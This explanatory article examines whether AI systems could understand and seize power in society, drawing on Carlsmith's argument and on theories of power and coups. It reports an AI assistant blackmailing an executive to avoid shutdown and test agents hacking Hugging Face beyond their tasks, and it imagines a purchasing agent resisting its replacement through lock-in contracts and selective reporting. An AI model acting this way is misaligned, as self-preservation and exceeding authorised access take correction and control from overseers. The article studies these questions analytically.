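# Can AI systems understand and pursue power in society?

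## What is the claim that AI does not understand power well enough to take it?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans can no longer take it back. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI companies disagree about whether this could happen. Those who think it could usually assume that a capable enough machine would work out how to gain power over people and then act on that knowledge. Some critics reject this assumption. They argue that power in a society depends on offices, loyalties, laws and habits, which a computer program does not understand and could not act on even if it did. In their view, people may do a great deal of harm with AI, but AI systems will not take control by themselves.

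This form of the claim combines views from a mathematician, several social scientists, a few essayists, and a philosopher writing with an AI entrepreneur. Someone who holds one of these views may well reject another.

### Language models and AI agents

Most of the dispute now concerns large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and developers train it on large amounts of text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, such as a recipe, a contract or a general's memoir. Nobody writes rules about contracts or generals into it, so whatever knowledge of society it has at this stage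 comes from how people write about society.

Developers then train the model further, and much of this later training uses tasks with checkable results, such as repairing a program until its tests pass. The algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Unlike text training, which rewards matching what a person wrote, task training can reward a method that no one wrote down or intended, as long as the result passes the check. The complaint that a model only repeats descriptions of power therefore fits a model trained only to predict text better than it fits one with long practice at tasks.

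To make an AI agent, developers give a language model tools, memory and a task, and let it take many steps without a person approving each one. In *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026), the mathematician David Mumford describes one such design from the AI company Anthropic, in which the model can send search queries, run outside programs and see the results, and store what it will need later. Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville, said at a conference in Seoul that a tool stays under a person's direction, while an agent with access to email, financial accounts and other systems can act much more independently (Việt Nam News, *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks*, 2026). The engineering term "agent", as used here, leaves open whether the system is an agent in the philosophical sense.

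Another distinction that applies to all the evidence is between a system's capability, which is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to choose. A model that could write an effective blackmail letter may refuse nearly every request for one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, stressed to Yascha Mounk that OpenAI had first switched off the safety controls used in the public versions. The episode is therefore a better guide to capability than to what a public version would do. It is still relevant to propensity because the agents went beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators had not authorised, as OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* concedes.

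### The four parts of the claim

The composite claim contains four statements, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Understanding: AI systems lack the concepts they would need to grasp what a society is and how power in it works.
2. Agency: AI systems are not agents. They are tools that carry out purposes set by people.
3. Motive: AI systems would not seek power, because they want nothing that power would help them get.
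4. Efficacy: an AI system could not bring a takeover about alone, however clever it was.

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping version of the claim that AI cannot understand power well enough. In Dormehl's interview *Why AI will never rule the world* (2022), Smith argues that every AI system is mathematical, that nobody can model consciousness, will or intelligence mathematically, and that machines therefore cannot emulate them. The first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book had a chapter on why machines will not master social interaction. The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the core argument unchanged. If the argument is sound, it applies to every future computer as well as today's.

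Mumford makes a narrower version of the claim. He argues that language models do not understand even the phrase "real world", because they have no senses and have taken in writing about vast numbers of alternate worlds. People need about twenty years to learn to plan with others and read their wishes, and he thinks agents will need something comparable. He treats this as a huge engineering problem, and warns that in the meantime an agent with real powers, a narrow goal and no social understanding can do serious damage. So he accepts much of the premise that AI lacks understanding, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it.

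The part of the claim about agency has more defenders. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) sets a high bar for agency, requiring an intention of one's own, an internal representation of one's situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. The paper argues that AI systems get their purposes from outside, and that ChatGPT's answers vary because developers built random parameters into it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* similarly calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and compares them to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. Kaplan objects to any wording that credits the systems with intent. The idea is also common in public argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI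 risk, found it in eight speakers, who reasoned that because AI systems are tools without independent will, the danger to civilisation comes from human misuse.

Smith argues that a machine that cannot have a will cannot have an evil one, so the only thing to fear is the people behind the machine. The publisher's summary of the book, quoted in Mind Matters' *New Routledge Book on AI* (2023), also rules out AI systems able to "will" a takeover. The Internet Governance Project, answering the physicist Max Tegmark, says that AI cares only about what we tell it to care about. Unlike Smith's argument, this allows a machine to have a goal, though one that people gave it. The theory of instrumental convergence tries to explain whether such a goal is enough to make power worth having, a question Smith's argument does not address.

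The efficacy part of the claim depends on what a takeover would involve. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* describes a villain with a fiendish intellect who cannot perform any physical action without a prosthesis or an accomplice, and so must persuade, bribe and blackmail an army of conspirators. It argues that forecasters of doom overrate raw intelligence. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, similarly told the university that computer scientists are often poor judges of the social and political implications of technology. He is criticizing the people who predict takeovers, and he could be right about them however well AI understands power.

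Even if no machine could run a conspiracy, people could lose control to AI in other ways. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard argument for catastrophe, which includes a gradual route as well as a sudden one. In the gradual route, AI systems gain power and resources until they control the future. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and counts some AI systems as actors in society that already wield power through the institutions that use them. People might also hand control to AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects doing so in Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*, where he distinguishes automating particular tasks from handing over the governing of society.

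A sceptic about takeover needs only one of the four parts to be true, because if taking control requires understanding, agency, motive and efficacy together, the lack of any one would prevent it. Each part therefore depends on a second premise, usually unstated, that a takeover requires whatever AI is said to lack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes a premise of this kind when it observes that training pushes AI systems towards more complex strategic behaviour whether or not they consciously strategise as people do. The parts also differ in how long they are meant to hold. Landgrebe and Smith say "never", while Mumford describes the systems of 2026, so his account could be right about those systems and still not apply to better-designed ones.

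### The position that the claim denies

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, gives a specific version of the argument that critics oppose. It has six steps: (1) by 2070, it becomes feasible to build AI systems of a certain kind; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but are still attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing serious harm; (5) the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5 per cent, then raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

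The systems in question have three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of an objective. The third is strategic awareness, which means this model is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

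Carlsmith offers two test questions for strategic awareness: what would happen if the system had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off? A strategically aware system has a model of the world that would let it answer these about as well as a human can. A system can plan well without knowing anything about power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, meets the second condition, planning, but not the third, strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board.

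Conversely, a language model might contain an excellent account of how governments fall and still not qualify, because Carlsmith requires that the system use that account in making its own plans. Producing a plan is not enough either. A text predictor that writes an excellent business plan on request has not chosen its output to advance any objective. A high score on a political science exam would therefore show that a system has the knowledge, but not whether that knowledge guides anything it does.

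Pursuing power takes less "real" understanding than many critics suppose. Carlsmith asks only that a system come close enough to planning with a model of the world that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as doing so. The system need not be conscious, and it doesn't matter where its objectives came from. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* requires an agent to make conscious decisions, but a system could meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions without making any. A missing ingredient counts against his argument only if it makes a difference to what the system does.

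The four parts of the sceptical claim conflict with different parts of Carlsmith's argument. If the understanding part is right, AI systems lack strategic awareness, and if the agency part is right, they lack agentic planning. The motive part could be true even of systems that have both, if they would not seek power. If the efficacy part is right, either no system will have the advanced capabilities or its power-seeking would not grow to the scale of all humanity. Carlsmith leaves some room for this last possibility, since he chose his conditions to be closer to necessary than to sufficient and allows that some systems that meet them might not be very threatening.

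In 2021 he thought that the AI systems of the day were some combination of unable to plan and strategically unaware, but that judgement is too old to be evidence about the systems of 2026. The language model he had in mind was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before and which did little except continue text. Companies have since built agents around far stronger models, and OpenAI now writes of agents that build on one another's discoveries. These developments don't prove strategic awareness, because a program can find its way through a computer network without understanding what a board of directors is.

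### An example: the port authority's purchasing agent

Suppose a port authority has put an AI agent in charge of purchasing. The agent invites bids for crane parts and diesel, compares them, places orders up to a fixed sum and answers suppliers' emails. After a year, the board votes to replace it with a competitor's product at the end of the quarter. The agent can read the minutes of that meeting. What would the agent have to know, want and be able to do to avoid being replaced?

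Some of the knowledge is easy to get, since the minutes record the vote and any current language model can explain what a board is. The agent would also have to recognize that the decision affects it and that it will place no orders afterwards, which is a local version of Carlsmith's question about being turned off. It is harder to learn what the minutes leave out, such as who will actually make the switch, how firm the majority is, which member owes her seat to the mayor, and whether a month's delay would run into a budget freeze and end the project. A human purchasing manager learns these things in informal conversations. By Carlsmith's standard, none of this knowledge counts as strategic awareness until the agent uses it in its plans, for example when planning the next purchase order.

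The agent might have a standing preference for remaining in use, but it could obstruct the board without one. It has been instructed to keep the port supplied, and if its plans extend into next year, it may treat its own removal as a threat to supply, much like a strike at the crane factory. Or it may complete the quarter's orders and write handover notes for its successor, even though it had every means to obstruct the board.

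The AI can use email, the ordering system and part of a budget. With these it could sign a three-year contract that works only with its own software, send the board alarming figures about the cost of switching, or encourage a friendly supplier to complain. All of these moves work through people, and a clerk who found one odd could stop it.

Mumford retells two of Anthropic's experiments that come close to this case. In the first, an AI office assistant had the goal of furthering its company's aims. The researchers planted emails that revealed the chief executive's affair, and the assistant then learned that he meant to turn it off for an upgrade. It threatened to expose him if he went ahead. In the second, an agent ran an office vending machine, and an employee asked it, as a prank, for a one-inch cube of tungsten. The agent did not recognise the joke. It concluded that many employees wanted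 such things, ordered a supply and emptied its account when the cubes did not sell. The researchers supplied the leverage in the first experiment, so it does not show that an agent would find any for itself in a real port.

The purchasing agent might also stay in place without doing anything to protect its position. *The Digital Gorilla* describes how institutions find it easier to build on the AI systems they have than to rethink their work without them. By the end of the quarter, the port's staff may have forgotten how to buy crane parts any other way, and the board may let its decision lapse. The agent would then have stayed without knowing about the vote or wanting to survive it. It would still have only the power other people gave it, because its orders move diesel and crane parts only while the suppliers, the bank and the port's staff keep treating them as the authority's orders.

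## What is power over a society?

The port authority's purchasing agent has a password to the ordering system, an email account, and the use of part of a budget. Writers on AI takeover would call these a small amount of power. Most social theorists would say the agent has power only to the extent that it changes what the suppliers, the staff and the board do. An argument about whether AI could take power can easily go wrong if it switches from one of these ideas of power to the other.

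The first idea, from Carlsmith, is that power is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. The philosopher Adam Bales follows him in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Money is the standard example, but technology for computing or generating energy also qualifies, as does access to other people's systems. The definition is useful for forecasting because it lets us predict that an AI system will find money useful without knowing what the system is trying to achieve. It doesn't explain how money or access turns into control over people, and Bales treats the step from AI systems gaining power to humans losing theirs as needing its own argument.

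A takeover requires societal power, the ability to determine what people and institutions do, even when they resist, and to keep doing so over time. Social theorists have disagreed for a century about what this ability consists of.

### Power as a relation between people

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance of getting one's way within a social relationship even against resistance, whatever that chance rests on. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl looked for a definition that would let researchers measure power. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who directs drivers off their usual route does have power over them. On this view, A's power over B is A's ability to make B do something B would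 not otherwise do.

Dahl measured A's power over B as the difference between two probabilities, p1 − p2. Here p1 is the probability that B does something if A acts, and p2 is the probability that B does it if A does not act. Dahl called this difference M, after the German word *Macht*. His example is a student, Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. When the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and A has no power over B in that matter.

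Suppose the port's board has a 40 per cent chance of reversing its decision to replace the agent if the agent sends it alarming figures about the cost of switching, and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. The agent's power over the board in this matter is the difference, 0.3. Dahl notes that his measure does not depend on intent. He restricted it to people and human groups such as offices and governments, but only because he thought these gave researchers enough to study, and he gave no argument that a machine could not have power in this sense.

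Dahl also distinguished power from its base, which is everything a person can use to affect what others do. A president's base includes patronage, the veto and personal charm. Dahl called the base inert because it doesn't change any senator's vote until the president uses it, for example by promising a judgeship. Most of what the takeover literature calls power is a base in this sense. The purchasing agent's budget is part of its base, but it gives the agent little power over a fuel supplier that already has more customers than it can serve.

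One of Dahl's conditions for a power relation is that A's act must come before B's response. This condition can change who we conclude is in charge. Dahl described a company whose president announces policies that the top officials always carry out, but an investigator finds that the head of sales first suggested every one. Similarly, the agent at the port may draft every purchasing plan before the director signs it and the staff follow it. Anyone who watched only the signing would miss the agent's part in the decision.

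Later theorists thought this approach identifies only the most visible kind of power. Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. The first, which the website Social Theory Applied traces to Dahl's definition, is winning open decisions. The second, which Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described, is keeping a question from coming up for decision. Lukes added the third, which is shaping what people want so that they have no complaint to raise.

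The agent loses in the first dimension when the board votes to replace it. In the second, that vote may never take place if the agent prepares the board's papers and leaves out competitors' offers. In the third, the staff may not want a replacement if they have come to judge good purchasing by whatever the agent does well. Bales briefly mentions this third route as a way for AI systems to influence civilisation indirectly. It is hard to prove in any particular case, since staff who prefer the agent may be right that it does the job well. Dahl's formula could arguably cover all three dimensions, but applying it to the third would require knowing what the staff would have wanted if the agent had never worked there.

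### Powers that exist only while people accept them

The philosopher John Searle, in *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*, thinks that using the word "power" for both a president and a car engine is almost a pun. The engine's power is physical, while a president's powers are rights, duties, authorisations and permissions. Searle calls these deontic powers, and they exist only as long as people acknowledge them. They come with what he calls a status function, a role that a person or object has only because people collectively accept it. A ten-dollar bill, for example, works because people count it as money, not because of the physical properties of paper. Searle's general rule is "X counts as Y in context C", so a person who has met certain conditions counts as president in the United States.

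The agent's password is more like the engine. The ordering system accepts it, whatever anyone thinks of the agent, until an administrator revokes it. The office of purchasing manager, by contrast, exists only as long as the staff carry out the manager's orders, the bank honours the manager's payments and the courts would enforce the manager's contracts. If they all stopped, someone with every password could still send orders, but nobody would deliver the diesel.

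Searle's distinction also divides the resources listed in the takeover literature. Money is one of his main examples of a status function, and its holder can lose the use of it if a bank freezes an account or a court voids a transfer. Chips, generators and copies of a program are physical things that work for whoever controls them, though the chips need electricity, which somebody usually supplies under a contract. An AI system could therefore have a great deal of power in Carlsmith's sense and lose much of it within a day if enough institutions stopped honouring its claims.

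This supports scepticism about takeover less than it seems to, because people can recognise an office without knowing who is acting in it. A supplier that receives an order from the port director's account will ship the diesel whether the director, a thief or the agent wrote the email. A system could use deontic powers in this way for as long as the impersonation lasted, without anyone accepting it as a holder of power. People also go along with arrangements they dislike, out of habit or fear. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Invisible Geography of Power*, Searle held in a later book that all political power comes from below, even when someone exercises it from above. That must include dictators' power, so the acceptance he has in mind can be very grudging.

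The political theorist Hannah Arendt set a stricter condition, that power belongs to a group of people who act together. In her book on the subject, quoted in Time's *Books*, she wrote that power is "never the property of an individual". *The Weakening of Power Through Violence*, from the Hannah Arendt Center, explains that in her view a person is in power only to the extent that others empower him, and can lose that power at any moment. In *Reflections on Violence* (The New York Review of Books, 1969), she also objected to treating power, authority and violence as synonyms, and to the conviction that the central question of politics is who rules whom.

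By Arendt's definition, the purchasing agent would have no power of its own, however many systems it controlled. But a machine that cut off a city's fuel could still force the city's residents to do things. Arendt would presumably call that violence, while Weber's definition would count it as power. Her definition bears on what we should call such a takeover, and perhaps on how long it could last, but it doesn't rule one out.

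### Ten officers and a coup

Whether people go along with a new ruler depends partly on how many others they expect to go along. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modelled such decisions, in which each person either joins or stays out, as with a strike or a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before joining looks better to him than staying out. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons, one because he cares little about the cause and the other because he has more to lose.

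Suppose ten army officers are deciding whether to join a coup, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must join before he does. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The officer with threshold 0 joins first, so the officer with threshold 1 joins too. With two officers in, the officer with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all ten have joined.

If the officer with threshold 1 were slightly more cautious and needed to see two others join, the coup would shrink from ten officers to one. The first officer would still act, but nobody would follow him, because the other nine would all need at least two to go ahead of them. The average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

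Granovetter's own example compares two almost identical crowds of a hundred people in a square. He points out that newspapers would describe the first as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. He also gives the general rule. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, with thresholds now written as shares of the group, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by step t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r. After the first of the ten officers acts, r is 0.1. F(0.1) is 0.2 in the original group, so the coup grows, but it is 0.1 in the changed group, so the coup stops.

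The number of officers who join depends heavily on which one becomes more cautious. If the officer with threshold 5 moves to 6 instead, five officers join before the coup stalls. If the officer with threshold 9 moves to 10, nine join and only he stays out.

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that real coups are coordination problems of this general kind. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data about 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. As the historian Danny Orbach summarises the argument in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Singh rejects the ideas that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side or a violent election won by the more popular one. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the side that would win,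 and they felt responsible for their soldiers.

Granovetter's simple model assumes that each officer can see how many others have joined. In a coup they often can't, and Singh starts from the point that choosing the wrong side is very dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Plotters therefore try to persuade the officers that the outcome is already settled, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. He therefore thinks that plotters who seize a broadcasting station should announce that they have won instead of spending time arguing that their cause is just. A false report of support can create real support. In the ten-officer example, suppose that only one man has acted but a false report convinces the rest that two have. Both officers with threshold 2 join, making three. That brings in the officer with threshold 3, and eventually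 all ten take part.

The method can also defeat a coup. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in 1991, Boris Yeltsin's side was much weaker, but in Singh's account it convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters lost confidence that their troops would obey and called off the attack on the parliament. Past failed coups can also protect a government. In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little, 2017), officers want to join a coup only if others do. After a government survives an attempt, they all know that it is fairly strong. They may then hold back however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to do the same.

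Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh gives too little weight to the beliefs people hold before a coup begins. In July 1944 the German officers who tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Once it became clear that Hitler was alive, the claim lost credibility, because both sides assumed German soldiers would not turn against him while he lived. In Japan in February 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor, whom both sides regarded as divine, ordered the army to put down the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels captured a major television station and made their broadcast, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach also notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana.

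These studies suggest that to seize power in this way, an AI system, or anyone else, would have to know the officers' individual thresholds as well as the general mechanism. A system trained on text could learn the mechanism from the published literature, but the thresholds are not recorded there. A plotter who knew only the average threshold could not tell whether ten officers would take part in the coup or only one. Officers have good reason to hide how far they would go, and may not know themselves until the coup begins. Someone who can influence what the officers believe about one another needs less of this private information, but has to judge which claims they will find credible and which other channels could contradict them. The German plotters failed even though they had spent their whole careers in the army they were trying to win over.

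The model also applies to people who might resist. Suppose ten clerks at the port each think the agent's three-year contract looks wrong, but each would object only after two colleagues had done so. None of them would object, so the agent would meet no resistance even though all ten disapproved and it had done nothing to deceive them.

### Can a computing system hold power itself?

This section has so far applied Dahl's formula as though the agent itself could hold power. Many people would say the power belongs to the port authority, which put the agent to work. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) tries to say when each description is right. He first distinguishes "power to", the ability to get things done, from "power over", a relation in which one party can control another. AI increases both, but he thinks power over raises distinctive moral questions, because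 even someone who uses it for good ends puts others in a position of inequality.

One party can have power over others by directly making their lives better or worse, changing their options, or influencing what they believe and want. Computing systems are already involved in all three. A risk score can affect whether a court keeps someone in jail before trial, software can disable a leased car as soon as the driver misses a payment, and a search engine determines much of what its users learn. Lazar calls automated systems that people use in these ways "Automatic Authorities."

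He measures power over others by its degree, its scope (how much of a person's life it covers) and its concentration (how many people one party has power over). A very small degree of power can matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose ten million voters are evenly divided between two candidates, and a system can raise each voter's chance of choosing one of them from 50 to 50.5 per cent. In Dahl's terms, its power over any one voter is only 0.005, but that candidate's expected lead is 100,000 votes. At the other extreme, the purchasing agent may be able to ruin a small supplier of crane parts but has no influence on how the supplier's owner votes or where she lives.

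Lazar argues that an automated system can itself hold power. If a system causes a change that would count as an exercise of power had a person caused it, the system at least appears to exercise power. When the system only applies rules that someone wrote into it, that appearance is misleading and the power belongs to the people who installed it. The same is true whenever its designers or operators effectively control it. But if its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works too fast and at too large a scale for them to control effectively, the system itself may hold the power. As a rough test, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, A could do otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls A. Lazar thinks conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly have power over their users. He adds that a system need not be conscious or morally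 responsible to pass the test.

Several of Lazar's own examples support the view that the power belongs to whoever deploys the system. When Elon Musk decides that Twitter should adjust the algorithm that ranks its posts, a vast number of people see different things, and it would be odd to say that the algorithm had power over them and he did not. The company behind COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, chose one understanding of fairness over another, and that choice affected thousands of cases. Lazar agrees that in such cases AI multiplies the power of the people in charge. The disagreement is about whether this is always true. Landgrebe and Smith would have to say that it is, because they think no machine can have a will.

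Whether ChatGPT or OpenAI has power over ChatGPT's users depends largely on what "effective control" means. OpenAI does not choose individual replies, but it can retrain the model or withdraw it. The model has power if effective control means control over each reply, and the company has it if being able to change or withdraw the whole system is enough. They could both have power, as a bank and its loan officer do. The loan officer has real power over applicants, although the bank can dismiss her, because she uses her own judgement in each case and the bank rarely checks. Similarly, the purchasing agent could have some power over suppliers while the board had power over the agent. That would not yet be a step towards takeover, which requires that people be unable to take the power back.

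*The Digital Gorilla* sets a test that is easier to pass. It places some AI systems beside people, the state and enterprises as a fourth centre of power. An entity counts as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around its operations, must treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. A system that freezes bank accounts for suspected fraud can qualify. A market does not, because it has no clear boundaries and makes no decisions that anyone could attribute to it. The paper compares AI systems with companies, which the law came to treat as actors for practical reasons, not because anyone thought they had minds. That legal treatment does not settle whether a group such as a company is an agent in a deeper sense.

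The proposal lists five forms of power: economic power, control over information, influence over how people interpret it, recognised authority, and physical force. It finds that AI is currently strongest in the two that concern information. Its view of authority is close to Searle's, since it holds that AI systems have only the legitimacy that people and institutions lend them. One of its examples is the algorithm that the British government used to assign school grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after public protest the government went back to teachers' assessments. While the grades stood, they affected students' prospects much as an examiner's decisions would have. But the government could still abandon the algorithm, which fits the view that the government had held the power throughout.

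The port's agent would be harder to classify once the staff depended on it. It would probably then be an actor by the test in *The Digital Gorilla*. Under Lazar's test, someone would have to find out whether the board could still control it in practice. The board would still have the legal right to switch the agent off, but if that meant three months without reliable fuel deliveries, its members might disagree about whether they were still in control.

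## Can a computer model a society at all?

A plotter can't predict what ten particular officers will do just from knowing how coups work in general. Landgrebe and Smith think no computer can ever fully close this kind of gap between general knowledge and specific predictions. They argue that societies, conversations and brains are all systems that mathematics can describe only in part, and that a computer can only do mathematics.

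The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, set out the argument of their book in eight steps. Its core takes four:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. To build a machine with that intelligence, engineers would need a mathematical model of the system that predicts what it does.
3. Mathematics cannot supply such a model for a complex system.
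4. Therefore no machine can equal human intelligence.

The book's title adds a fifth step, that machines without such intelligence will not rule the world. Critics have disputed all five steps, but the second, third and fifth matter most for the question of power.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, which behave in ways that explicit equations can capture. A logic system can have many parts. A nuclear reactor is a logic system while it runs as designed, but becomes a complex system if it gets out of control.

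The book names seven features of complex systems, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon explains in a review on Philosophie.ch. A complex system gains and loses parts over time. Its parts play different roles and can change them. All the basic physical forces typically act in it together, and a steady supply of energy keeps it from reaching equilibrium. Its boundary with its surroundings shifts. Small differences at the start can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, and most of the mathematical argument depends on this feature.

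The weather is a physical example, and a port is a social one. Staff leave and new shipping lines arrive. A customs officer may become a supplier's consultant, and a new law may bring the truck drivers outside the gate under the port's authority. A quarrel between two crane drivers may end by lunch or grow into a strike. Only the feature about physical forces has no obvious social counterpart.

In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the cases at once. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) illustrates this with an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over time each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so the history of one molecule represents the rest. This is no longer true once somebody shakes or heats the bottle.

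They also borrow an example from economics, a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The expected factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5 per cent. Suppose four players start with $100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible results of two rounds. They finish with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, but three of the four players have lost money.

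A few lines of arithmetic describe the gamble completely even though it is non-ergodic, so non-ergodicity alone cannot make a system impossible to model mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack the recurrent patterns that a model needs. But societies do have some recurrent patterns. For example, ports buy more heating oil before winter, and boards tend to put off awkward decisions until after an election. The dispute is about how much of social life such patterns cover.

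Non-ergodicity matters for AI because of how a neural network learns. Training reduces the average error on n past examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the network's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures the gap between them. A low average error on past examples makes a low average error on future ones likely only if both sets come from the same distribution. If the purchasing agent learned its job from ten calm years of fuel prices and a war then closes a strait, its good record doesn't guarantee good decisions afterwards. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human affairs always present this problem, because the process that produces the data keeps changing. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that the agent will fail, and a human manager who learned the trade in the same ten years has no guarantee either.

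### Conversation, and what the second edition added

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, applied the argument to conversation, which they regarded as the foundation of human society. What a person says next depends on far more than the previous remark, and they concluded that no known type of mathematical model fits such a process. They also thought that conversations vary as much as human culture does, so nobody could ever collect enough of them to train a machine. Much of what people mean stays unsaid, so nobody could recover it from the words alone.

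One of the book's examples is the length of a pause. A pause that is right at a memorial dinner would be too long at a cocktail party, and the right length changes again if the other person glances at a phone. At the port, the director might learn more from a board member's silence after a question about the budget than from the minutes of the meeting.

The first edition came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, according to *In Our Own Image* (2024). In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith apply the same arguments to language models and add a chapter on the status of physics. They also add material on practical intelligence, which they think works unconsciously yet dominates human behaviour. They think no machine could acquire it, because nobody could produce the training data. This extends their original argument more than it revises it. They now describe language models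 as partial models of a complex system. They say these models can produce mostly correct syntax, but deny that such partial models could ever be combined into a model of the whole system.

### Is the model impossible, or only out of reach?

Rapaport notes that the claim that nobody can model complex systems could mean either that nobody now knows how or that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second in their book. They compare the problem to the halting problem, the task of writing a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist, because assuming that it does leads to a contradiction. Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They survey existing methods, show that these fall short, and cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg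 about what mathematics will never achieve.

Smith's description of the obstacle fits the weaker meaning better. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), he said that overcoming it would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. That would make success very unlikely, but as Rapaport points out, calculus itself was once unimaginable.

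Some defenders of AGI think physics guarantees that a computer could simulate the brain. They rely on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the right equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and everything around them. Nobody has these or knows how to get them. Even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce a single course of events and would not forecast what an open society will do next.

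They respond similarly to the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. The theorems establish that suitable settings exist, but not that training will find them. The theorems also assume that the function is fixed, which may not be true of a society.

These replies succeed against anyone who thinks physics or network theory guarantees AGI, but they also involve a large concession. The book says a solution is impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, 2023). In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith write that they claim only that the relevant models are unobtainable in practice, not that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. That is much closer to Rapaport's weaker reading, and it leaves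 open how near to such a model someone might get.

Simon suspects that people can get near enough when they try, and mentions two NASA missions to asteroids. These are a poor example, because Landgrebe and Smith accept that equations describe the gravitational motion of the solar system well. The weather is a fairer test. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) themselves compare a machine's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partly imitates the weather. Forecasts are partial and fail beyond a week or two, but captains still use them to plan voyages.

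### Does a machine need to copy the brain?

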